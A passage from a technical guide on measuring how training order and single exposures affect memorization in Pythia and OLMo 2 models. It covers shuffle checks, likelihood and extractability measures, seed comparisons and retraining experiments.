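Researchers can fix this by comparing texts within one stage and shuffling positions only within that stage. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that their test then remains valid as long as the developer shuffled the data within the stage. Each epoch should also count as a stage. Kuditipudi and colleagues treat the deduplicated Pythia models' second pass through the data as separate from the first, as do Lesci and colleagues. This is some evidence, though not proof, that each pass had its own shuffle.

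If the mixture changes gradually within a stage, the researcher can stratify by comparing early and late texts from the same source, then averaging the results over sources. The permutation test then exchanges positions only between texts from the same source. Stratifying works if the order within each source is random.

### Blocks of one kind of text

A loader can use every text exactly once and still mix them badly. For most of its 32B run, Marin chose the text for position $k$ with the formula

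$$(ak + b) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $a$ shares no factor with it. Take $N = 1{,}000{,}001$, $a = 10$ and $b = 0$. The first 10,000 positions then use items 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 99,990, all from the first tenth of the file. If the file is sorted by website or date, so is the start of training.

Near step 190,000, the training loss on Marin's first attempt at the final stage shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the planned mixture had not changed. The loss on held-out validation text stayed stable, so the likely cause was a change in the training text. Marin restarted the stage from step 160,000 with a Feistel shuffle, which scrambles the binary digits of each index over several rounds, and the shift disappeared. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the old shuffle, because Marin replaced some of the math data at the same time.

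Checking source shares would not have found this problem, because Marin's loader drew a fixed proportion from each dataset throughout the stage and the poor mixing was inside the datasets. The difficulty check is more likely to catch such a case, especially if the researcher plots the results by period. To correct for the problem, the researcher would need to stratify by groups finer than datasets, such as individual websites, within which the order looks random. Otherwise the whole block has to count as one observation, which may leave too few observations for a useful estimate.

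Sequence length can vary over the course of training by design. One of Ai2's loaders builds each batch from sequences of a single length and can change how often it picks each length during an epoch. Researchers can check for this by plotting sequence length against training step, and correct for it by comparing only sequences of equal length.

### Neighbors packed together

Documents in the same packed sequence also share a date, so their dates are not independent. In Pythia the neighbors are random, but the usual OLMo loader shuffles only after cutting the text into sequences, so documents that were adjacent in a file enter training together. Ai2's alternative method, which fits whole documents into sequences, works through one source file at a time by default. Neighbors are then likely to share a source, and perhaps a topic or a website.

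This need not bias the average, but it reduces the effective sample size. If five documents share a sequence and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as about 2.3 independent documents. Counting them as five independent documents makes the margin of error too small. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation within sequences, preferably after subtracting a reference model's score.

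The researcher can fix this by clustering, which means treating each sequence as one unit. In the permutation test, all the documents in a sequence then move to the new position together. The t-distribution shortcut no longer applies to individual documents, but it can be applied to the average score of each sequence. Sequences from the same stretch of training may also vary together. Lesci and colleagues sampled ten batches from every 1,000 steps and ten sequences from each batch, then calculated margins of error with a bootstrap (a method based on resampling) that allows for dependence between periods and between checkpoints.

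### A validation set that was not deduplicated

Validation text is an imperfect comparison group because, although the model never trains on it, it was not part of the training shuffle. The Pythia developers confirmed to Lesci and colleagues that they had not trained on the Pile's original validation set. For the deduplicated models, however, near-duplicates were removed from the training text but not from the validation text. Repeated boilerplate is usually easy to predict, and some validation texts may have close copies in the training data. Both would raise the validation scores and make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

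A placebo test shows whether this matters by checking that the training texts and the validation texts have the same average score before exposure. If they don't, the simplest repair is to use training texts that the model has not reached yet as the comparison group, since they went through the same deduplication and shuffle. After a full epoch, no such texts remain, so the researcher has to deduplicate the validation set in the same way and remove anything with a close match in the training data. Alternatively, the researcher can measure how much each group's average score changed between a checkpoint before the exposure and one after it, then subtract the validation texts' change from the training texts' change. This difference-in-differences estimate allows the two groups to start at different levels, provided their scores would have changed in parallel without the exposure.

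## Choosing the measure, and why studies of the same models disagree

After dating the texts and checking that the groups are comparable, a researcher still has to decide what to score at each checkpoint. The Pythia developers used one measure and concluded that training order hardly affects memorization, but two later teams found clear effects of order when they used another measure on the same family of models.

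### Log-likelihood

A researcher can get a text's average log-likelihood per token by running the text through the checkpoint once. The score responds to any change in the probabilities, even one far too small to alter what the model would write. It also takes little compute, because a moderate sample is enough. Lesci and colleagues scored about 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints, or about 1.6 million scores per model. Scoring every sequence of a full Pythia run at one checkpoint would take 146 million scores.

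The score depends mostly on the text and only slightly on exposure, so an effect shows up only in averages over many texts. Determining whether a model was trained on a particular text is much harder. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such tests barely beat random guessing on Pythia.

A log-likelihood also means little by itself. A score of −2.1 nats per token could belong to a hard text that the model has partly memorized or to an easier one that it never saw in training. The researcher therefore has to use unseen texts to estimate what the score would have been without exposure, and any difference in difficulty between the seen and unseen texts biases that estimate. A higher likelihood doesn't show that the model would reproduce the text or that it could answer a question about it.

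### Extractability

A text is $(k, \ell)$-extractable if the model, given $k$ tokens of it and always picking the most probable next token, reproduces the following $\ell$ tokens exactly. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues set both numbers to 32, a choice they call largely arbitrary. They note that trying all reasonable pairs would take about as much computation as training the models again.

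Checking one text takes no more compute than scoring its likelihood. If the true next token is the model's top choice at all 32 positions, the model will reproduce the passage, so one run over the true text is enough. The compute adds up because estimating the extractable share requires many texts. If 1% of texts are extractable, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, plus or minus about 20%.

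Extractability mainly detects changes in texts that were already close to the threshold, so it misses most of what an exposure does to a model. Suppose the model's top choice is right 95% of the time on some text, independently at each position. The chance of 32 correct tokens in a row is $0.95^{32}$, or 19%, and raising the accuracy to 96% increases it to 27%. If the top choice is right only 50% of the time, raising the accuracy to 51% still leaves the chance below one in a billion.

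The threshold also depends on the chosen prompt and continuation lengths. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) scored each sequence by the share of continuation tokens that the model got right. In the deduplicated Pythia models, far more sequences scored below 0.3 than scored high. The number of perfect scores rose almost exponentially with prompt length and fell with continuation length. Both effects were larger in the bigger models, so even a comparison between model sizes depends partly on the lengths. A graded score keeps information that the yes-or-no test discards. However, if the model writes its own continuation and skips one word, everything after it is misaligned and counts as wrong. Scoring the model's top choice at each position of the true text avoids this.

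Repeating a test can also change its result. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, re-tested Pythia sequences from an existing list of extractable text, and between 10% and 20% failed. They suspect small numerical differences in their hardware and software, since only a small fraction of tokens came out differently. A small fraction could produce that failure rate, because if 0.5% of tokens change at random, about 15% of 32-token passages contain at least one changed token.

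Counting extractable texts as memorized also assumes that the model could not have produced them without training on them, as Lesci and colleagues point out. This assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a numbered list or a standard legal notice, so including such texts mixes memorization with how easy the text is to predict. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, texts that a model seems to have memorized from a single exposure often turn out to be templates or common patterns.

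A researcher who knows the data order can check this assumption by running the same test on texts that appear in training only after the checkpoint. If 0.4% of those texts are extractable, compared with 0.5% of the texts the model was just trained on, exposure accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points.

### Factual questions and behavior

Questions test whether a model can use information that was worded differently in its training data. Biderman and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They gave the model four solved examples before each question and counted only exact answers as correct. They also tested addition and multiplication. On multiplication, the gap in accuracy between problems with the most and least frequent numbers in the training data widened during training.

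Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rarely got the arithmetic right, even with 16 solved examples. A study that measured accuracy in such a model would find no effect of exposure, whatever the model had retained. The log-likelihood of the correct answer is more informative here, because it can rise well before the model gives that answer.

Each question takes little computing, but building a useful set takes a lot of work, because someone has to write the questions in fresh wording and search for other documents that state the same fact. Right-or-wrong scores are also noisy. With accuracy near 50%, reducing the margin of error on the difference between two groups to one percentage point takes about 20,000 questions in each group. Studies usually assume, without saying so, that the model could not have known or guessed the answer without the document in question.

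Behavioral tests are the measures least directly tied to any single text. Many are multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to two options. In CrowS-Pairs, for example, the score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. Biderman and colleagues saw this score fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint, and left open whether the bias was really changing or the test was unreliable. Scoring the same checkpoints separately on two halves of the test would help distinguish these explanations, because real changes should show up in both halves.

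Free-form answers show more of what a model does, but researchers have to generate and grade many of them, and grading errors carry over into the results. With either kind of test, attributing a change between two checkpoints to particular texts assumes that the rest of the training in that interval would not have changed the behavior.

| Measure | What it responds to | Main cost | Hidden assumption about the score without exposure |
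|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Any change in the probability of the exact text | Many texts, but one pass each | The comparison texts are equally hard to predict |
| Share of tokens reproduced | Changes in the model's top choices | Same as log-likelihood | Same as log-likelihood |
| Extractability | Changes in texts already near the threshold | Large samples, because positives are rare | Zero, unless the researcher tests unread texts too |
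| Factual questions | Information usable in new wording | Writing questions and searching for other sources | The model could not have known or guessed the answer |
| Multiple-choice or free-form behavior | Tendencies across many situations | Many items, and grading for free-form answers | Other training in the interval had no effect |

### The Poisson result

Biderman and colleagues predicted that a language model would reproduce text from late in training word for word more often than text from early in training. Several of them thought that a model first adds new information and later works it into its general representation, and late text would have had less time for that second step.

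To test the prediction, they applied the 32-token test to the start of every training sequence, in training order. They then cut the run into slices of 512 sequences and counted the memorized sequences in each slice. If position makes no difference, every sequence has the same small chance of being memorized. If the sequences are also independent, the count $N$ in a slice closely follows a Poisson distribution:

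$$P(N = k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!},$$

where $\lambda$ is the average count per slice. With an average of 5, for example, about 18% of slices should have exactly five memorized sequences and fewer than 1% should have none.

The team checked the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which compares the slices' observed counts, sorted from lowest to highest, with the counts expected at the same ranks under a Poisson distribution. The points lie on the diagonal if the observed and expected counts match at every rank. The team found that the Poisson distribution fitted extremely well for the 12B model, both with and without deduplication of the data.

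They concluded that training order has little impact on memorization, so a developer could not protect a sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or end of training. They still recommended placing such texts at the beginning, because the developer might then notice the memorization before the run was over.

### Why later studies found an effect

Lesci and colleagues reached a different conclusion using log-likelihood and a comparison with text the models had not been trained on. At the end of the first epoch of the deduplicated run, the models had memorized the most recent texts most strongly, while many earlier groups of texts showed no detectable trace. The team advises developers to train early on texts they don't want memorized, because the model will then retain less of them. The Pythia paper had denied this benefit. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from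 the different measures and statistical methods. Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations in finished models that also favor an effect of order. Biderman, Khan and colleagues, whose lead author also led the Pythia paper, now say that refined methods have confirmed the original prediction.

Part of the explanation is probably the quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the slices by count and so discards their order in training. The plot would look exactly the same if the slices with the most memorized text were all moved to the end of the run. A trend can show up only indirectly, by making the counts more spread out than a Poisson distribution allows. Suppose the average count rises steadily from 4.5 to 5.5 per slice over the run's 286,000 slices. The variance of the counts is then 5.08 instead of 5, a difference too small to see on the plot. But the second half of the run would contain about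 71,500 more memorized sequences than the first, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 1,200. Comparing the two halves could therefore have easily revealed a modest trend that the plot would almost certainly miss.

Pooling texts from the whole training run also dilutes an effect concentrated near its end. Lesci and colleagues estimated that the effect of exposure to a text stopped declining after about 25,000 steps, so the exact timing of texts that appeared long before the final checkpoint would make little difference. In the deduplicated models, pooling also mixes texts used once in training with texts used twice.

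Even a better statistical test could miss the effect if the text is heavily duplicated. If a passage has $n$ copies scattered at random over $T$ steps, the last copy comes on average $T/(n+1)$ steps before the end. With 100 copies in a Pythia run, that is about 1,400 steps. The model was therefore trained on the passage recently, whether the researcher tests the copy from step 5,000 or step 140,000. Extractable text includes many such passages, so the tested position is often a poor guide to when the model was last trained on the text.

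This explanation could also apply to the flat result in the models trained on deduplicated data, because repeated passages survived the deduplication. Eichin and colleagues easily found extractable sequences with more than five copies in the deduplicated Pile.

Duplication is probably not the full explanation, though. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), which calls the reproduction of highly duplicated text recitation, reports that the total amount of memorized text in Pythia 12B grew over successive checkpoints while the share due to recitation fell. The total also grew more slowly than it would have if the model had memorized a constant share of its training text. These findings are compatible with the Poisson result because they concern how many texts each checkpoint has memorized, while the Poisson result concerns where one finished model's memorized texts lie in the training order.

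The yes-or-no threshold may be another cause. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure in OLMo 2 had an average effect of 0.022 nats per token, which makes a 32-token passage about twice as probable. For a passage with an average loss of 2 nats per token, the probability rises from about $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$ to about $3.2 \times 10^{-28}$. Measuring log-likelihood over enough texts can detect that increase, but it will almost never affect whether a passage counts as extractable.

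The evidence that training order affects likelihood is strong, because two teams found this effect using different statistical methods. It is less certain whether order makes a practical difference to extraction, because both teams' main results concern likelihood. The claim that order has "little impact" could still be roughly right for verbatim leaks.

Checking this would take little computing, because Eichin and colleagues drew their samples from an existing list of all the extractable sequences for each model. A researcher could divide the training run into periods and compare the share of extractable sequences in each, separately for rare and heavily duplicated text. A trend only among the rare texts would suggest that duplication caused the flat result. If neither group showed a trend, even with hundreds of thousands of sequences, the original conclusion would hold for extraction.

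### Texts that separate before the model has read them

In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues examined when memorized sequences begin to differ from other text. They used deduplicated Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, concentrating on the 1B model. For each model they chose 32 memorized sequences with more than five copies in the training data ("recited") and 32 with at most five ("recollected"). They compared these with two control groups of 32 sequences each, which had similar numbers of copies but could not be extracted from the final model. They removed code and sequences with repeated phrases.

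By step 256, the recited sequences already had a lower loss than the controls, and by step 1,000 the recollected ones did too. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost double the share in the controls. Extractability came later, with only about half of the memorized sequences passing the 32-token test by the middle of training.

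It would be easy to conclude that the model had memorized these texts in the first 1% of training, but for the recollected group the arithmetic rules this out. If a text has five exposures placed at random in 143,000 steps, the chance that at least one falls in the first 1,000 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{143}\right)^5 \approx 3.5\%.$$

For these models the figure is closer to 5%, because the copies are counted over a single pass through the deduplicated data, which takes only about 98,800 steps. Even if all 32 recollected sequences had five copies, the model would on average have been trained on fewer than two of those sequences by step 1,000. Most of the separation of the group as a whole must therefore come from something else.

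The most likely cause is that the memorized texts were easier to predict from the start. The team selected them because the final model could reproduce them, and a text made of common phrases is more likely to pass that test. Related texts may also have helped, since the copy counts include only exact matches of the 32-token continuation. Early exposure is more plausible for the recited sequences. A passage with 267 copies has an even chance of appearing in the first 256 steps, but the chance is only about 1.5% for a passage with six copies.

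The same caution applies to the study's predictions. The team used features from a single checkpoint to predict whether the final model would have memorized a sequence, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was already 67% to 69% up to step 256 and reached 96% at step 40,000. These features are useful for forecasting, but the predictions could be accurate because some texts are easy, even if the features don't reflect exposure. To isolate exposure, a researcher could match the groups on their loss at an early checkpoint, look up when the model actually trained on each text, and check whether the gap widens at that point.

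### An account of forgetting

The study also offers an explanation of why some texts need repetition. Each update moves the model's weights in some direction, and each text has a gradient, the direction in which its own loss rises fastest. The change in a text's loss caused by one component of an update is

$$\Delta \text{loss} = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u),$$

where $\Phi$ is the text's gradient averaged along the update and $u$ is the component that training subtracts from the weights. The two lengths measure how sensitive the text is to changes in the weights and how large the change is. The cosine, called the alignment, shows whether the change helps or hurts. A positive value lowers the text's loss, a negative value raises it, and a value near zero leaves it alone.

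In the 1B model, updates computed from the text itself had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls, so an exposure moved the weights more directly toward reproducing the memorized texts than the controls. Updates from other training data had a negative alignment with the recited sequences from step 256 onward, which grew more negative as training continued, while their alignment with the recollected sequences stayed near zero. On this account, ordinary training mostly leaves recollected text undisturbed but keeps overwriting what the model has stored about recited text, so only repeated exposure preserves the recited text.

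At each of a series of checkpoints, Eichin and colleagues inserted the sequences into a batch from the end of the training data and computed the update that would have followed. The results therefore describe what an exposure would do at a given checkpoint, not the effects of the exposures that actually occurred. They had to estimate part of the optimizer's state (the running averages of past gradients that scale each update) and leave out another part, because the Pythia release doesn't include that state.

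Because the data order is known, researchers can test this account directly. If it is right, the loss on recited text should rise noticeably between one real exposure and the next, while the loss on recollected text should stay close to its level after exposure, once researchers subtract the general improvement on unread text.

### Matching the measure to the question

The researcher should choose the measure closest to the claim, then estimate what it would have shown without the exposure. To test whether training on a text left any trace, the researcher can compare the text's log-likelihood with that of texts from the same shuffle that the model has not been trained on. A claim about privacy or copying needs a measure of extractability, with the prompt and continuation lengths fixed in advance and the rate among texts not trained on subtracted. A claim about knowledge needs questions in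 wording that the training data doesn't contain, preferably scored by the probability of the right answer as well as by accuracy. A claim about a disposition needs a behavioral test and usually a second training run, because knowing when the model was trained on individual documents rarely shows how it would have behaved without the exposure.

A single pass over a text gives its log-likelihood, the share of tokens predicted correctly and its extractability, so researchers studying memorization can record all three with almost no extra computation. They should name one of them as the main outcome before looking at the results, and test directly for a trend across training steps instead of checking whether the pooled counts fit a distribution.

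## Adding a comparison run: another data order or a restart from a checkpoint

Within one training run, researchers have to use other texts to estimate the score a text would have had without exposure. This works when there are thousands of texts and the outcome is each text's own likelihood, but not when the outcome is a property of the whole model, such as its score on a gender bias test. Suppose that score jumps between steps 70,000 and 71,000. The model trained on about a million sequences in that interval, the learning rate fell slightly, and scores fluctuate anyway. The run passed through that interval only once, so scoring more texts can't separate these causes.

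A comparison run takes the least compute when the developer has already released one with another seed, because it then needs scoring but no training. A restart takes more, because the researcher loads a checkpoint, changes some of the batches that followed it, and trains for a few hundred steps. For OLMo 2 1B, 500 steps take about 1 billion tokens. Repeating a whole stage takes the most, at 50 billion tokens for the same model's mid-training. The gap narrows when a study needs several conditions and repeats, since twenty restarts of 500 steps add up to 42% of that stage.

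### Released runs with other seeds

Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds train on mostly the same texts at different times. At a checkpoint partway through, some texts have appeared only in run A and others only in run B, so each run provides the counterfactual for the other. Let $D(x)$ be run A's log-likelihood for text $x$ minus run B's. The average effect of exposure is then

$$\hat\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\bar D_{\text{A only}} - \bar D_{\text{B only}}\right].$$

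If $D$ averages +0.03 for texts that only A has trained on and −0.01 for texts that only B has trained on, the effect is half the difference between these averages, or 0.02. The remaining 0.01 is a general difference between the runs, which the subtraction cancels. Halfway through a pass over the data, each group contains a quarter of the texts, but after a complete pass both groups are empty because both runs have trained on every text.

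OLMo 2 1B's mid-training stops just short of a complete pass through its data. According to Banaei and colleagues, the seed-42 run used 12,212,224 of the 12,570,760 sequences in Ai2's files. The seed determines which 2.9% are left out, so about 348,000 sequences should have been in the seed-42069 run but not the seed-42 run, and about as many in the seed-42 run but not the seed-42069 run. Comparing these two groups at the final released checkpoints would be a randomized test of inclusion that requires no training, but the study doesn't report this comparison. Some of the left-out sequences would come from documents whose other parts were used in training. For text that also appeared in the first stage, the comparison would measure the effect of an additional exposure rather than a first one.

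The PolyPythias runs are harder to match. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed has its own packed sequences, so researchers have to match documents rather than sequences. The seed also changes the starting weights, so a difference between two runs could come from either the weights or the data order.

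Comparison runs are mainly useful for showing which changes happen regardless of data order. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn gender agreement and shifted sharply toward words for men. The shift came at about the same point across seeds, so it probably depends on the stage of training and the overall mix of text, not on particular documents. A researcher with only one run couldn't see this and might search those batches for the documents responsible.

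Runs with different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 from step 10,000 on (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). At that kappa, two runs would choose the same answer about 62% of the time if answers were spread evenly over four options. Because answers vary this much with the seed, a change in one answer after one batch is weak evidence that the batch caused it.

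Ten runs are still a small sample. Even if the run under study has the largest jump of the ten, the p-value is 0.1. A faulty run can also distort the comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, both with sudden spikes in loss. Researchers should check a run's loss curve before using it as a control.

If there is no run with a second seed, a researcher can create a comparison run by restarting from a late checkpoint and reshuffling the remaining training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this with models of 3 million parameters, repeating as little as the last 2% of training. The new order changed the models' writing enough that the researchers could tell from 320 tokens whether a text came from the original run or a reshuffled one, with an approximate p-value below 0.001. Ai2's three mid-training runs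 of OLMo 2 allowed a similar test at full scale. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was about 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model, though the p-values varied a lot because there were only two comparison runs.

### Repeating a stage with documents chosen by coin flip

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues reported the most complete experiment of this kind. They started from Ai2's OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from the end of the first training stage and repeated all 23,852 mid-training updates in the seed-42 order, with their own documents inserted. They used Ai2's released seed-42 run as the control, so they had to train only one model.

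Most of the candidate documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The team grouped documents from the same source by length, sorted each group by how hard the documents were for the starting checkpoint to predict, and paired neighboring documents. For each of the 7,814 pairs, the team randomly chose one document to insert and held out the other. The main result comes from 4,832 pairs for which the search of the earlier training data had found no substantial overlap with either document. The team inserted the chosen document from each of these pairs once.

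The inserted documents replaced original text, so the amount of training stayed the same. Each document started at the beginning of a 4,096-token sequence and took up as many sequences as it needed, and original text filled any space left in the last one. The insertions replaced 24,081 sequences, or 0.197% of the positions, spread across the stage except for its first and last 1%. Ordinary training documents often start partway through a sequence, so this arrangement may make the effect slightly easier to detect than usual.

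For each document $d$, the gain is the difference in average log-likelihood per token between the new model and Ai2's:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d).$$

If $a_i$ is the inserted document in pair $i$ and $b_i$ is the held-out one, the estimate is the average difference between their gains over the $N$ pairs:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_N}{N}, \qquad \delta_i = \tau(a_i) - \tau(b_i).$$

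The second subtraction matters because the held-out documents, which neither model had trained on, also gained 0.0243 nats per token on average. The inserted documents gained about 0.0464, so omitting the second subtraction would have roughly doubled the estimate.

The average effect of one exposure was +0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0212 to 0.0229. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. If exposure had no effect, each pair's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the team randomly flipped the signs of the differences 100,000 times to test whether chance could explain the result. None of the resulting averages was as large as the observed average.

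The differences had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect, so a single document's gain is weak evidence of whether the model trained on it. A randomly chosen inserted document had a higher gain than a randomly chosen held-out one 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents, the test flagged only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

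The experiment estimates the effect of inserting thousands of documents together, so it can't isolate the effect of inserting just one. The text they replaced can also affect the comparison. Some of the removed sequences contained the originals of edited Wikipedia pages used in another part of the study, so the control had trained on relevant text that the new model missed. The team found no consistent bias from this, but researchers should record what they remove as well as what they insert.

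One group of documents also shows why the control model is worth testing alone. The team inserted 278 papers as text derived from their LaTeX source, while the held-out partners had text extracted from PDFs. The control could already tell the two groups apart with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing, so the formats differed in difficulty before any exposure. When the team scored both groups in the same format, the score fell to 0.48 or 0.47. They left this group out of the pooled results.

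### How well another seed replaces the exact control

To see how much the exact control matters, Banaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with Ai2's seed-42069 run as the control. That run used the same recipe and data files but a different data order, and it hadn't trained on the inserted documents.

| Control | Average effect (nats per token) | Chance that an inserted document outscores a held-out one |
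|---|---|---|
| Same seed | +0.0221 | 76.7% |
| Different seed | +0.0221 | 74.5% |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | not comparable | 60.3% |

The comparison run with a different seed gave the same average effect and kept 92% of the advantage over guessing (24.5 points out of 26.7). Detecting the effect reliably took 14 pairs, compared with 13 when the seed was the same. The two Ai2 runs gave almost identical average scores to documents that neither had trained on, and the difference for a single document had a standard deviation of 0.0075, which added about 12% to the variation within pairs. The earlier checkpoint was a much worse control because it had not been through mid-training, so its scores also differed for reasons unrelated to the inserted documents.

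For measuring an average effect on likelihood, a released run with another seed is nearly as good as an exact control if it uses the same data mixture. This result depends on the documents having been randomly included in one run and left out of the other. With ordinary training text, both runs will usually have trained on the document by the end, so the comparison works only at earlier checkpoints or for text that one run left out. The result also doesn't carry over to single answers or bias scores, which vary much more between seeds.

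### Changing the documents behind a behavior

A researcher who wants to know why a model learned a fact has no inserted document to score. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a recipe for this kind of question:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behavior at a particular checkpoint.
2. Search the batches just before that checkpoint for documents that might have caused it.
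3. Change those documents, retrain from the previous checkpoint, and compare the result with a model retrained on the original batches.

They tried it early in the training of OLMo 2 1B and 7B, retraining the 1B model for 500 steps and the 7B model for 150. To get enough checkpoints for the 1B model, they first retrained it from scratch for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps.

Their first test used simple facts such as "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada". They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly and kept doing so until a set later step. They then replaced every document in the preceding batches that mentioned both names in the fact (0.5% to 4.7% of documents). Accuracy on the newly learned facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. Documents that mention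 both names therefore help the model learn the fact, but they don't account for all of the learning. Some of the rest may come from earlier batches, which the team left unchanged.

When the team replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model no longer learned the facts. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of all documents, which could have disrupted training overall, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed. A further control that replaced the same number of unrelated documents would make the result more convincing. When documents with both names were moved from later batches into earlier ones, the model learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

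For gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This changed less than 1% of the text and reduced bias in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. This result supports the Pythia team's earlier finding, in a different model family and at an earlier point in training. However, there were few test items, with only 18 sentence pairs in the smallest group.

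Multiple-choice questions were harder to link to documents because they often contain no pair of names to search for. The team used a keyword search and a neural search that compares texts by meaning. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. The table shows accuracy on questions the model had just learned, averaged over three runs:

| Test and model | Original batches | Keyword matches replaced | Neural matches replaced |
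|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the baseline of about 25%. When the team instead added matching documents, those found by keyword search raised accuracy on all three tests in both models. Those found by neural search raised the 1B model's accuracy by only 0.7 points on MMLU and lowered it by 1.6 points on OpenBookQA.

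Poor matching probably explains some of these weak results. GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of the sampled matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and search method. If changing the matched documents has no effect, the search may have missed the documents that mattered.

All these results describe the model immediately after 150 to 500 altered steps, near the start of training. Nobody continued the altered runs to the end, so the models might have learned the same facts later from other documents.

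### Why an unmodified control is necessary

The team chose these questions because the model answered all of them correctly at the checkpoint. But retraining on the same data from the same starting point gave only 78% to 90% accuracy (the table's column for the original batches), so part of what looked like learning was chance.

Comparing the altered run with the original checkpoint would count this loss as an effect of the documents. For MMLU in the 1B model, replacing the neural matches would seem to reduce accuracy by 14 points, from 100% to 86%, but the drop is only 3.8 points relative to the retrained control. The same problem occurs in reverse with questions chosen because the model got them wrong. In the experiments that added documents, models retrained on the original batches answered 12% to 21% of those questions correctly, although the original score was zero by definition.

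Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences between identical reruns to the way training is divided among GPUs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can grow over many updates. The team therefore repeated each condition, including the unmodified one, three or five times. Those repeats are enough to establish that the largest effects are real, but the 3.8-point drop is only about 2.3 standard errors. The repeats also used the same altered batches, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a different stretch of training.

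Banaei and colleagues did not train their own unmodified control for mid-training. They used 16 GPUs, while Ai2's run had used 256, and some software settings that affect rounding also differed. These differences could have caused part of the gain in the held-out documents. The coin flip still protects the estimate of the exposure effect, because hardware differences should affect both halves of the pairs equally on average. Without randomization, an unmodified run on the same hardware would be essential.

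### Reproducing the state of the original run

A checkpoint used for a restart must include the optimizer's state (its running averages of past gradients) as well as the weights. Ai2 includes this state in the checkpoints it releases in its own format, and Banaei and colleagues loaded it at the start of their run. The standard Pythia downloads don't include it, so researchers should look for copies in EleutherAI's own training format.

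If the optimizer state is missing, a researcher can restart from an earlier checkpoint and train on the original batches for a while before changing anything. With the settings used for OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, the optimizer's old running averages would contribute less than 1% after 100 updates, so the new averages should soon be realistic. The first few updates might still make the weights differ from those of the original run, so the altered run and the control should both branch from the same point after this warm-up.

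The learning rate has to continue from the right place in its schedule, and the batches have to stay in their original order. Adding even one sequence to OLMo's files changes the shuffle for the whole run. Banaei and colleagues avoided this by working out which sequence the loader would read at each position and writing new files to match. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents inside existing batches. In more than 96% of cases, the substitute had exactly the same number of tokens as the original, so the surrounding text didn't move.

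Using the same version of the training code also matters, because the published settings don't always describe what the code does. Ai2's configuration for OLMo 2 1B sets the weight of one part of the loss to $10^{-5}$, but the code ignores this and uses $10^{-4}$. The learning rate also reaches zero slightly early, so the last 11 updates don't change the model, and their roughly 5,600 sequences have no effect even though the data order lists a training step for each. A filter for repetitive text excluded 43 of the inserted sequences from the loss, including the only sequence from each of two documents that the study counts as seen once.

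Before changing anything, a researcher can test the setup by retraining from one released checkpoint to the next on the original data. The retrained model won't match the released checkpoint exactly, but its average loss on a large sample of text should be very close, and so should its gain on the texts from those batches. A clear gap suggests that the optimizer state, the learning rate or the data is wrong. The researcher should then score every model with the same code, because different implementations round differently. In the OLMo 2 study, scores for the same document differed by up to 0.0029 nats per token between two implementations, about an eighth of the average effect of an exposure.

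## Separating how often a text was seen from how recently

When a text has many copies in the training data, the model has trained on it more often than on a rare text, and usually more recently. If frequent texts score higher at some checkpoint, either difference could be the reason. Even a perfect shuffle of the training data doesn't remove this link between count and recency.

### Why frequent texts are also recent ones

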